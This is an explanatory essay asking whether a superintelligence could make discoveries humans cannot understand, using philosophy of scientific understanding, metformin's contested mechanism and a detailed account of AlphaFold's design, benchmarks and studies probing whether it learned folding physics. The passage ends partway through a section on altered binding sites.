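# Could a superintelligence make discoveries that humans cannot understand? AlphaFold and other precedents

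## What it means to understand a discovery

Scientists have begun to use artificial intelligence systems whose answers prove correct although nobody can follow how the systems arrive at them. The usual example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's family of neural networks that predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins. AlphaFold does one kind of job. A superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, would do nearly all of them, and some people expect that it would make discoveries which humans could not understand. Their argument has three premises:

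1. Some AI systems already reach correct results by steps that people cannot follow.
2. A superintelligence would do so in nearly every field.
3. Human understanding has limits.

The conclusion is that people would fail to understand some of a superintelligence's discoveries.

The premises sound reasonable, but the argument has two weaknesses. The first premise is about how a result is reached, while the conclusion is about the result itself, and a person can often understand a result without retracing how someone else found it. The third premise is ambiguous. It may mean only that people can work out a limited amount in a given decade, or it may mean that some truths require concepts a human mind cannot form, which philosophers call cognitive closure. The weaker reading does not support the conclusion. Judging the argument requires an account of what understanding is and the ways in which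 people can lack it.

### Knowing that and understanding why

Understanding a fact takes more than knowing it, because it requires grasping how that fact connects with others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), someone can know that it is raining just by opening their eyes, with no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm describes the difference as the step from knowing that an eclipse occurred to understanding why it occurred. On one prominent view, which he traces back at least to Aristotle, a person takes that step by learning the cause.

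Philosophers of science distrusted the notion of understanding for much of the twentieth century. Carl Hempel, an influential theorist of explanation, pointed out that an answer can relieve someone's puzzlement and still be scientifically useless. The philosopher Henk de Regt later distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, since either can occur without the other. A useful test of understanding therefore has to be based on what a person can do with a result.

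The philosopher James Woodward proposed such a test. An explanation, on his account, has to answer what he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates it with the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. The strength of the field is

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant. Suppose that a student got this formula by fitting a curve to measurements. The student can already say something about changed conditions: at twice the distance, the field is half as strong. But the formula is no help if somebody bends the wire into a loop or flattens it into a sheet. A student who derived it from Coulomb's law, which gives the force between electric charges, can work out the loop and the sheet too. That student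 also knows which changes would make no difference, such as painting the wire another colour. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and it grows with the range of such questions that a person can answer.

Prediction machines create a difficulty for the test. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that always correctly predicts the outcome of a particle physics experiment, the products of a chemical reaction or the function of a protein. A physicist with access to it could answer any question about changed conditions by asking again. Krenn and Champion think that scientists would remain dissatisfied, since they would still want to understand how the oracle reached its answers. They seem right, because the physicist would have no general principle from which to derive the answers and could not answer new questions if the oracle broke down.

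De Regt proposes that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it "without performing exact calculations". For example, anyone who knows that gas pressure comes from molecules striking the walls of a container can see, without arithmetic, that heating a sealed tin will raise the pressure. On this account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. Whether a theory is intelligible depends on the skills of the people using it, so a theory that baffles one generation of physicists may be intelligible to the next.

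The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* points out that a just-so story, made up afterward to fit the observations, seems able to meet this criterion. Someone could tell an equally neat and false story about why a machine's answer holds. Woodward's test guards against this if somebody does the experiments, because a false story will sooner or later lead to wrong predictions about changed conditions. The two tests work best together. Someone understands a result if they can say, without going back to the machine, why it holds and what would change if the conditions changed.

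### Three ways of not understanding

The standard terms for the machine's side of the problem come from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines a weaker and a stronger form of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the outcome deserves belief. It is essentially epistemically opaque to a person if, given their nature, they could not know all of those elements.

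Both forms depend on who is trying to understand. One mathematician may have to check a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to count. Humphreys holds, however, that most simulations are essentially opaque to every human being, because the computations are so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce them. The obstacle there is largely the volume of arithmetic, which is very different from lacking the concepts to grasp what it means. A patient person could presumably verify any single line, but there are too many lines to check them all.

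Humphreys's definition covers processes. The claim about superintelligence covers discoveries as well, so the definition has to stretch. One can ask his question about the steps by which a system reached a result, and one can ask it about the reasons that make the result true. For those reasons one can then ask whether people merely lack them now or could never have them. This gives three senses of "cannot understand":

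- An *opaque method* is a way of reaching a result that people cannot follow, even if the result itself is plain.
- An *unexplained result* is a result that people know to be correct although nobody can yet say why it holds.
- A *result beyond human reach* is one that no person could come to understand, whatever time, teaching and tools they had.

A result can be explained even if the method that produced it is opaque. A computer may find the two prime factors of a large number by a search that nobody could retrace, but anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. Someone may also later find a transparent way to reach the same result. Humphreys concedes that if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that scientists can now only simulate, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear.

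Access to every step is not enough for understanding either, because the steps may not provide an explanation. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that could track each molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of computer tape, and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise properties of interest in it, such as turbulence or temperature.

The first premise of the three-premise argument is that the methods are opaque. Concluding that humans cannot understand the results also requires showing that the results themselves lack an explanation and that no explanation people could grasp will ever be found.

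### Metformin, a drug without an agreed explanation

Metformin, the most widely prescribed drug for type 2 diabetes, is a test case from medicine in which AI played no part. According to *Reframing metformin as a gut-targeted glucose-lowering therapy*, researchers first appreciated how strongly it lowers blood glucose in 1929, doctors in France began using it for diabetes in 1957, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1995. Clinical trials show that a drug works by a method anyone can follow, which is to assign patients at random to receive the drug or not and then compare the two groups. Such a trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without showing how.

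The accepted explanation of how metformin works has changed several times. According to *Metformin inhibits mitochondrial complex I in intestinal epithelium to promote glycaemic control* (Sebo, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026), researchers before the 1990s thought that the drug mainly made tissues such as the gut use more glucose. Better tracing techniques then showed that it reduced the body's own production of glucose, and researchers turned their attention to the liver. The leading idea was that metformin blocks complex I, a large protein assembly that helps mitochondria supply the cell with energy. But in patients on normal doses, the drug reaches the concentrations needed to block complex I only in the intestines. Some researchers looked for other targets in the liver, while others found that metformin did not reduce glucose production at all in people with prediabetes or early diabetes.

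Sebo and colleagues tested whether metformin works by shutting down complex I in the gut. They bred mice whose intestinal lining makes NDI1, a yeast enzyme that can stand in for complex I and that metformin does not block. If the drug works this way, these mice should resist it, and to a large extent they did. In ordinary mice, metformin made the intestines take up glucose and turn it into lactate. It did not do this in the altered mice, and their blood glucose fell much less after a dose.

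This experiment applies Woodward's test by changing one factor while holding the rest steady to see whether the effect changes. The explanation also extends to berberine, a plant compound with an unrelated structure, which lost its glucose-lowering effect completely in the altered mice. It may also explain why metformin lowered glucose when the mice swallowed it all at once but not when they sipped it in their drinking water. The team suggests that sipping never brings the concentration in the gut high enough.

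The question is still open. The altered mice resisted metformin only in part, so the drug may have other targets, or the yeast enzyme may be an imperfect substitute. A rival explanation is that metformin acts in the brain. *Low-dose metformin in the brain* describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues with mice that lacked a signalling protein, Rap1, in the central nervous system. A dose of 150 milligrams per kilogram of body weight lowered blood glucose in ordinary mice but not in the mice without Rap1. Sebo and colleagues gave similar doses, 100 or 200 milligrams per kilogram, so the findings are hard to reconcile by supposing that low doses act in the brain and high doses in the gut. The drug may need to act in both places.

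*Beyond the Liver* (Khan and Khan, 2026) cautions that the evidence for the brain mechanism comes mainly from animals and that the mechanism's importance in humans is uncertain. *Metformin* (Bailey, Gwilt and Brand, 2026) attributes the drug's action to the liver, gut and peripheral tissues together, and says that its cellular effects differ by tissue and dose.

Researchers are gradually explaining how metformin works. They can answer many more questions about changed conditions than the French doctors of 1957 could, but they still disagree about the main one. Nothing in the record suggests that the explanation is beyond human understanding. Researchers have been held up by the ordinary difficulty of finding out what a molecule does inside a living body. Patients have benefited from the drug for almost seventy years without an agreed explanation, so useful but unexplained knowledge existed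 before AI.

Crooked Timber (2026), a blog written by academics, notes that people have long recognised in nature, the mind and society the kind of opacity Humphreys describes. Writers long used the word "sympathy" for mechanisms whose beginning and end they could see but whose workings they could not. Humphreys's claim to novelty is narrower, so this history does not contradict it. In his account, scientists became able in the 1940s to automate the passage from a theory to its application, which made parts of their own method inaccessible to them, and not only the things they studied.

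### Why a neural network's numbers do not read as reasons

People at least write the equations for a simulation, but they do not for a neural network, which is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a stored number (a "weight"), adds up the products and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights start random. During training, a procedure runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. After many repetitions, the outputs become accurate. Developers choose the layout of the network, the examples and the measure of error, but not the weights, of which there may be millions or billions.

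Developers can print out every weight, but the printout would explain about as little as Weinberg's tape, because no weight is labelled with its purpose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field that tries to work out what happens inside networks, states that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind what their systems can do. Early researchers hoped that each unit would stand for one recognisable thing, but they found that a unit tends to respond to several kinds of feature, so reading a network unit by unit does not yield a list of what it takes into account.

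A neural network can learn a strange method even for a trivial task. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which nine plus five makes two. A person would add the numbers and then subtract twelve. The network instead learned a technique based on Fourier transforms. In effect, it used sines and cosines to turn each number into a position on a circle, then added the numbers by combining rotations. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked this out only afterwards, by analysing the trained network's internals. The network's answers were never in doubt, but its method was opaque until they did this analysis.

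Whether such effort can succeed on large networks is an open question. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), most existing techniques rely on running the network and recording its activity, or on other access to its internal states, rather than on reading the weights directly, and some now extend to larger models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) is less optimistic, reporting that researchers have so far dissected toy models or small fragments of larger ones. They also have no accepted measure of whether an explanation reflects what a network computes or is an interpretation that humans have imposed on it.

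## How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

Google DeepMind has published how it built and trained AlphaFold 2, the version that made the system famous, and independent assessors have measured how well it works. Nobody can explain AlphaFold's predictions by reading its weights, but we can use the published account to distinguish the parts of the method that people understand from the parts they don't.

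### The folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, each called a residue, of which there are twenty common kinds. Inside a cell, the chain usually folds into one particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The order of the residues is easy to find because it follows from the DNA. The shape is much harder to find, and working it out by experiment can take months or years for a single protein. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the structures of around 100,000 unique proteins were known, compared with billions of known sequences.

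The main evidence that a protein's sequence determines its shape comes from experiments on ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 residues. Four bonds between sulphur atoms help hold it together. They join eight residues in pairs, and eight residues can be paired in 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 ways. In his Nobel lecture, *Studies on the Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains*, Anfinsen (1972) described how his group broke these bonds and let them re-form while urea kept the chain unfolded. This produced a scrambled mixture with about 1 percent of the enzyme's normal activity. When they removed the urea and added a little of a chemical that lets the bonds swap partners, the mixture gradually turned into normal ribonuclease, with the one correct pairing out of 105.

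The test tube contained nothing that could have served as a mould for the enzyme. Anfinsen concluded that a protein in its normal surroundings takes the shape that gives the whole system the lowest free energy, much as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. If so, the sequence and the surroundings together determine the shape, and someone who could calculate the energies accurately enough could predict that shape.

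Trying every possible shape would take far too long. Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, considered a protein of 150 residues, whose shape depends on 300 rotations about bonds in the chain and 150 further angles for the side chains. He estimated that it has 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations. Ten settings for each of the 300 rotations would be enough to give that number. Yet proteins fold in a few seconds, which leaves time to try about 10⁸ configurations at most. At that rate, a full search would take more than 10²⁹² seconds, while the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Anfinsen made a more cautious estimate for an enzyme of 149 residues. He allowed each rotating bond only two or three favoured positions and still arrived at between 4¹⁴⁹ and 9¹⁴⁹ shapes, or roughly 10⁹⁰ to 10¹⁴².

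Levinthal concluded that proteins do not search at random. He thought short stretches of the chain quickly form stable local arrangements, which then guide the rest. In *Levinthal's paradox*, Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992) showed with a simple mathematical model that little guidance is needed. If locally wrong arrangements have slightly more energy than right ones, by a few times the energy of ordinary thermal jostling, the folding time drops from impossibly long to biologically realistic.

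This explains how a protein can fold quickly but not what shape it will have. Some researchers tried to calculate the shape from physics, but the simulations were too slow for even moderately sized proteins, and their models of the forces were not accurate enough. Others looked for evidence in evolution instead.

### Clues from related proteins

Most proteins have relatives in other organisms, with similar shapes but somewhat different sequences. Random mutations change the residues, and natural selection tends to remove the changes that disrupt the fold. Anfinsen noted that residues on the outside of a protein can vary widely, while those packed into its core must stay the same or be replaced by others of similar size and chemistry.

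Suppose two residues touch in the folded protein, one positively charged and the other negatively charged, so that they attract each other. A mutation that makes the negative one positive would push them apart and might ruin the fold. If a second mutation then makes the other residue negative, the attraction returns. Over millions of years, the two positions will therefore tend to change together.

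In an invented example, a biologist collects 100 related sequences and looks at positions 12 and 47, which always carry a charge:

| | Position 47 positive | Position 47 negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Position 12 positive** | 3 | 47 |
| **Position 12 negative** | 48 | 2 |

Each position is positive in about half the sequences. If the two positions varied independently, each of the four boxes would hold about 25 sequences. Instead, 95 of the 100 sequences have opposite charges at the two positions. This gives the biologist reason to suspect that residues 12 and 47 lie next to each other in the folded protein, although 34 other residues separate them along the chain.

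The pattern is only a hint that two residues touch. Related species share residues because they share ancestors, whether or not those residues touch. If residue 12 touches residue 30, and residue 30 touches residue 47, then 12 and 47 may vary together without touching each other. A method that relies on these hints has to weigh thousands of them against one another and find a shape that fits as many as possible.

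### From the alignment to a structure

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for relatives of the protein. The team built one of these databases, which covers about 2.2 billion sequences. Standard software lines up the relatives in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each sequence and one column for each position in the chain. AlphaFold can also use a few known structures of related proteins if the search finds any.

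The network then works with two arrays of numbers, one representing the alignment and the other, called the pair representation, containing an entry for every pair of residues. A protein of 100 residues therefore has 10,000 entries in its pair representation. Each entry is a list of numbers that encodes how the two residues relate.

Both arrays pass through 48 blocks of a component that Jumper and colleagues named the Evoformer. In each block, the network uses the alignment to update the pair representation, through an operation much like the biologist's tally. For every two positions, it multiplies numbers that stand for their residues in each sequence, then adds up the products across the sequences. If +1 stood for a positive residue and −1 for a negative one, positions 12 and 47 in the example would give 3 + 2 − 47 − 48 = −90, while positions that varied independently would give a total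 near zero. The real network uses many numbers for each residue, and training determines what they stand for. The network also uses the pair representation when it combines information within the alignment, so a guess about which residues are close can change how the network weighs the evolutionary evidence.

Another set of operations makes the entries for different pairs consistent with one another. If residue 12 is 6 ångströms from residue 47, and residue 47 is 5 ångströms from residue 80, then residues 12 and 80 can be at most 11 ångströms apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) A table of pairwise relations describes a possible object in space only if it respects this kind of limit for every three residues. The Evoformer therefore updates the entry for each pair using the entries that link both of its residues to a third. It combines these entries by multiplication and by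 attention, an operation in which the network calculates how much weight to give each piece of information. Jumper and colleagues found that either method alone was enough for high accuracy, but that using both was more accurate.

After the last block, the structure module turns the numbers into a shape. It treats each residue as a free-floating rigid body and starts with all of them at the same point, facing the same way. It then moves and rotates them in several rounds, guided by the pair representation, and works out the angles of the side chains. By design, rotating the whole molecule does not affect the calculation.

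The structure module often breaks the protein chain while it works, which allows it to adjust distant parts at the same time. A penalty late in training discourages breaks in the final structure, and a conventional physics program can repair any that remain. This repair step removes impossible bond angles but does not make the predictions measurably more accurate.

AlphaFold then feeds its output back into the network as input, which the team calls recycling. In the standard set-up, the data go through the whole network four times. Recycling improved accuracy markedly and added little training time.

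### The confidence score

AlphaFold also gives each residue in a predicted structure a score, the predicted local distance difference test (pLDDT), which estimates how well the residue's predicted surroundings would match an experimental structure.

*Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* describes the underlying test, which takes pairs of atoms that are close together in the real structure and checks whether the prediction preserves the distance between them to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The score is the share of pairs that pass, averaged over the four thresholds. Suppose two atoms are 8 ångströms apart in reality and 9.5 in the prediction. The error of 1.5 ångströms passes at the 2 and 4 ångström thresholds and fails at the other two, so the pair counts as half right.

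Calculating the true score requires the protein's true structure, which is available during training but not when someone uses AlphaFold on a new protein. The developers therefore trained a small part of the network to predict the score. This predicted score, called pLDDT, ranges from 0 to 100. A pLDDT of 90 or more counts as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as high, 50 to 70 as low and anything less as very low.

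Jumper and colleagues checked the score against 10,795 protein chains whose structures became public after the training data ended. A straight line fitted to predicted and actual accuracy had a slope of almost exactly one, and the correlation was 0.76. The score is a good guide on average, though it can mislead in individual cases. A score of 95 gives a biologist reason to rely on that part of the structure, but it doesn't explain why the chain folds that way.

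### The CASP14 blind test

The best evidence that AlphaFold 2 works comes from CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, which researchers have held every two years since 1994. The organisers choose proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not released, so teams cannot look up the answers. Teams receive only the sequences. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, teams typically have three weeks to return their predictions, and the organisers deliberately pick targets that are harder than a random selection of new structures.

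The main measure is the global distance test, which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the prediction over the experimental structure and calculate the percentage of residues that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions, then average the four percentages. John Moult, a computational biologist who co-founded CASP, considers a score of about 90 competitive with experimental results.

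AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 at the fourteenth CASP in 2020, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020). Its median was 87.0 on the hardest targets, which resembled no known structure. The best groups had scored about 40 on such targets in 2016, and the first AlphaFold had scored about 60 in 2018.

DeepMind put the average error at about 1.6 ångströms. Jumper and colleagues later reported a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, excluding the worst-fitting 5 percent of residues. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms on the same measure. CASP also ranks groups by summing how many standard deviations they score above the average on each target. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives AlphaFold's total as 244.0 and that of BAKER, the second-placed team, as 92.1.

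To test whether AlphaFold was accurate beyond CASP's targets, Jumper and colleagues ran it on 3,144 newly released protein chains with no close match in its training data. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms. Experimenters also found the predictions useful. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who served as a CASP assessor, said AlphaFold's models enabled his group to determine a structure they had failed to solve for nearly a decade.

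### AlphaFold 3

Proteins usually act with other molecules, attaching to DNA, other proteins and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 2 could not model most of these partners because its structure module was designed around amino acids. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that replaces this module with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use.

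To train a diffusion model, developers take a correct structure, shift its atoms by random amounts and train the network to recover the original positions. The network has to learn local details, such as bond lengths, to correct small shifts, and the overall arrangement to correct large ones. To make a prediction, the network starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness in stages. The procedure treats every atom alike, so it applies to drugs and RNA as well as proteins. AlphaFold 3 also gives the alignment a much smaller role and replaces the Evoformer with a simpler component that works mainly on the pair representation.

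The new design introduced a new kind of error, because a diffusion model may invent a plausible structure for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 and its relatives usually represent these stretches as long, loose loops, so the team added structures predicted by one of these older models to the training data, which greatly reduced the problem.

Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on 428 structures of proteins bound to small molecules, counting a prediction as correct if it placed the small molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position. AlphaFold 3 did far better than Vina, a standard docking program, even though only Vina had information from the protein's solved structure. On RNA, AlphaFold 3 outperformed other automatic methods but did worse than the best entry that had help from human experts.

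### The database and AlphaFold's successors

In 2022 DeepMind released predicted structures for nearly every catalogued protein. The AlphaFold database holds more than 200 million of them, but experimenters had deposited only about 251,000 protein and peptide structures by January 2026, according to *From structure prediction to ligand–target recognition*. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that an international group has since added almost two million high-confidence predictions of proteins bound together.

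Entries in the AlphaFold database can go out of date because biologists correct the protein sequences they are based on. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) compared the database's 20,504 full-length human structures with the June 2025 release of the main sequence catalogue and found that 631, about 3 percent, no longer matched.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In August 2026, Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the company had broken up the team. Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for the AI company Anthropic. Moult told Randolph that DeepMind had accomplished what it set out to do, but that many related problems remain unsolved. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work,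 and researchers struggle to predict those shapes and how other molecules will bind to them.

Other groups have continued this work. Several open-source programs, including Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, now roughly match AlphaFold 3 at predicting how small molecules bind to proteins, according to *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’* (Buntz, 2026). *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open atlas of structures predicted by the program ESMFold2.

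Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that DeepMind launched, said in February 2026 that its system, IsoDDE, more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a demanding test of unfamiliar proteins and drug-like molecules. The company has kept the design secret, so scientists who want to reproduce the result have to guess how it works. This secrecy, rather than the limits of the human mind, makes IsoDDE harder to understand than AlphaFold 2. The system's value for medicine is also unproven. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding in November, its drug candidates had yet to enter clinical trials.

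### What people designed and what the network learned

People made all the large decisions about AlphaFold 2, including the choice of the two arrays, the triangle updates, the floating residues and the training data. For training, they started with experimental structures released by 30 April 2018. To enlarge this set, they had an early version of the network predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch on the combined data.

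The developers also decided what would count as an error. The main measure lines up one predicted residue with its true counterpart, calculates how far all the atoms are then from their correct positions, and repeats this for every residue. During training, they also hid some residues in the alignment and scored the network on how well it filled them in. A network can do this well only if it learns relations between positions, such as the one between positions 12 and 47.

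The network learned the rest in training, which adjusted its weights. Nobody gave it a formula for measuring how strongly two positions vary together, or a rule for hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that hold much of a protein in place. The structures it predicts still have correct hydrogen bonds. It can also predict the shape of some proteins that fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing molecule in blood, even though the input does not include the haem.

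AlphaFold 3's design suggests that the hand-made parts matter less than they seemed to. While working on AlphaFold 2, the developers found they could remove most of the structure module's complexity with only a modest loss of accuracy, and in AlphaFold 3 they dropped its special treatment of rotations altogether. The alignment has been harder to do without. AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls sharply with fewer than about 30 related sequences, though having more than 100 helps little. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape but can refine the details largely without it.

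To see how a prediction develops, AlphaFold's developers attached a separately trained structure module to each of the network's 48 Evoformer blocks. Each protein went through the blocks four times, which gave 192 intermediate structures. For a bacterial protein called LmrP, the network reached the final shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the pieces through almost all the blocks. Researchers can therefore watch a prediction take shape, but they cannot tell from these structures what evidence led to each change, or whether the network has learned any of the physics that makes a real chain fold.

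## What remains unexplained about AlphaFold and its predictions

AlphaFold outputs the coordinates of a protein's atoms. A biologist can display the structure, see which residues line a pocket, and compare it with experimental results, but nobody can follow the calculation that produced it. Why the protein chain folds into that shape, and by what path, is a separate question that AlphaFold's developers did not build it to answer.

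The two gaps could be connected. If the network learned the physics of folding, its weights might contain an explanation that people could one day extract. If it mostly learned to match new sequences to familiar shapes, reading the weights would teach biologists much less about proteins. Researchers have tried to find out which is closer to the truth by giving AlphaFold unusual inputs and, more recently, by altering the numbers inside similar networks.

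### Signs of a learned energy function

The best evidence that AlphaFold learned physics comes from Roney and Ovchinnikov's *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (2022). They started from Anfinsen's principle that a protein takes the shape with the lowest free energy. They proposed that AlphaFold might have learned a function that scores how well a shape suits a sequence, and that it needed the alignment of related proteins only to get near the right shape. They called this function an energy, using the term more loosely than physicists do. Its optimum only had to be near the true structure, and its values had to generally track how likely the sequence was to adopt a given shape.

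Roney and Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold candidate structures of varying quality as templates, the input meant for known structures of related proteins. They supplied the target protein's sequence but no alignment. They blanked out each candidate's own sequence and removed most of its side chains so that the network could not just match one sequence to another. They then ranked the candidates by AlphaFold's confidence, adjusted for how closely its output resembled each candidate.

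AlphaFold ranked thousands of candidate structures for each of 133 proteins, and the correlation between its ranking and the true one averaged 0.925, where 1 would be perfect. Rosetta, a program with a hand-designed energy function, averaged 0.760, and DeepAccNet, a neural network for judging structures, averaged 0.831. AlphaFold also outperformed every method entered in the CASP14 contest for ranking candidates. Yet when it had neither an alignment nor a template, its own predictions for the 133 proteins averaged only 0.408 on the TM-score, which measures similarity to the true structure from 0 to 1, so it could identify good structures that it failed to produce itself.

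Roney and Ovchinnikov then linked two copies of AlphaFold, using one to generate structures and the other to score them, and adjusted the structures to raise the second copy's confidence score. This substantially improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins, although the search sometimes got stuck on a wrong structure.

These results show that AlphaFold can rank shapes without evolutionary evidence, but not that it does so for physical reasons, since a network that had learned what real proteins usually look like might also do well. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* reports that AlphaFold's scores correlate with how strongly various proteins bind to the protein LC8. It concludes that AlphaFold has probably learned an energy function, but one that is unlikely to resemble nature's except near the energy minima.

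### The path a chain takes

Viewed in order, AlphaFold's intermediate structures can look like a protein folding. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, compared such sequences of structures with laboratory measurements. They collected data on 90 proteins that fold in a single step and 80 that pause at an intermediate shape, then tested whether the paths produced by eight prediction programs could be used to distinguish the two groups.

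One measure of a classifier is how often it puts two proteins in the right order when one is picked at random from each group. Guessing would score 0.5. The best of the seven programs that Outeiral and colleagues could run themselves, RoseTTAFold, scored 0.675. Chain length alone, which contains no information about the sequence, scored 0.739. DeepMind supplied AlphaFold 2's paths, but only one per protein, too few for this measure. On a simpler measure of accuracy, AlphaFold 2 scored 0.613, about the same as RoseTTAFold.

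The intermediate shapes matched experiment even less well. Chemists can tell which parts of a chain fold first by exposing it to heavy hydrogen, which replaces ordinary hydrogen more readily in the parts that are still loose. Outeiral and colleagues compared AlphaFold 2's paths with such data for nine proteins. For seven of them, the overlap between the contacts in AlphaFold's intermediate and those in the real one was about 0.1, where 1 is complete agreement. The other two were the smallest proteins in the set, which leave less room for error. The best programs, including AlphaFold, often produced intermediate structures with physically impossible overlaps between atoms.

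The title of the study claims more than these comparisons can establish. AlphaFold's training didn't reward it for passing through shapes in the order a real chain does. A network could learn the energies of finished structures and still reach them by a different route from a real chain. Outeiral and colleagues accept that the programs may model energies well close to the final shape, which is compatible with what Roney and Ovchinnikov found. But the study does show that biologists can't infer a protein's folding path from AlphaFold's calculation. A later review, *Navigating the landscape of protein folding and proteostasis*, still treats predicting folding pathways inside the cell as a task for future models.

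### Proteins with two shapes

Some proteins switch between two quite different folds, often when they bind a partner. A program that had learned the energies of proteins in general should find both. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues tested this on 92 such proteins in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024). Both shapes of most of these proteins were probably in AlphaFold's training data. Using several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3, along with two techniques for varying the alignment, they generated more than 280,000 predictions, which captured both shapes of 32 proteins, or 35 percent. They then tried seven proteins whose alternative structures were not in the training data, and AlphaFold succeeded with one.

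AlphaFold's confidence scores were misleading for proteins with two known shapes. With the most successful technique, about 30 percent of all predictions matched neither shape, compared with nearly 70 percent of the most confident predictions. Chakravarty and colleagues also applied Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking procedure to the two shapes of 76 proteins. It picked the more stable shape half the time, no better than chance.

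The bacterial protein RfaH suggests a reason. One end of RfaH can form either a bundle of helices or a rolled-up sheet of strands. When the team gave AlphaFold the sequence of this end alone, with no alignment and no recycling, all 25 predictions were bundles of helices, but in experiments the isolated end forms a sheet. The helical shape was probably in the training data, so Chakravarty and colleagues infer that the network had stored it and associated it with the sequence. Similarly, AlphaFold predicted that the human protein BCCIPα has the same shape as BCCIPβ, a close relative that shares 80 percent of its sequence, but its experimental structure is completely different. However, that structure shows BCCIPα attached to another protein, and BCCIPα may look more like BCCIPβ when alone.

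Chakravarty and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold has little or no knowledge of protein thermodynamics. That seems too strong for ordinary proteins. The two shapes of a fold-switching protein may differ only slightly in energy, so choosing between them is much harder than telling a good structure from a garbled one. The RfaH result is harder to dismiss, because the network produced a stored shape with high confidence although physics favors a different one.

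Later work supports the role of memory. Schafer and Porter (2024) tested eight fold-switching proteins on CFold, a version of the AlphaFold 2 network trained on fewer structures. Their paper, *AlphaFold2’s training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, attributes AlphaFold's successes to its training set. A review, *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, finds that deep learning models still tend to predict a single dominant shape.

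### Altered binding sites

Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the structure of a protein together with the molecules bound to it. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three other co-folding models by disrupting the site where a molecule binds. One test case was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues in the binding site help hold it there.

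Masters and colleagues replaced all 11 residues that touch ATP, first with glycine, which has almost no side chain, then with phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket, and finally with residues very different in size and polarity from the originals. All four programs still placed ATP in the pocket after the glycine changes. After the other two changes, some predictions shifted, but they were still strongly biased towards the original site, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

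To check what physics would predict, the team ran simulations that estimate how likely ATP is to stay bound:

| Version of CDK2 | Probability that ATP is bound |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 |
| Glycine in the pocket | 0.42 |
| Phenylalanine in the pocket | 0.00 |
| Dissimilar residues in the pocket | 0.00 |

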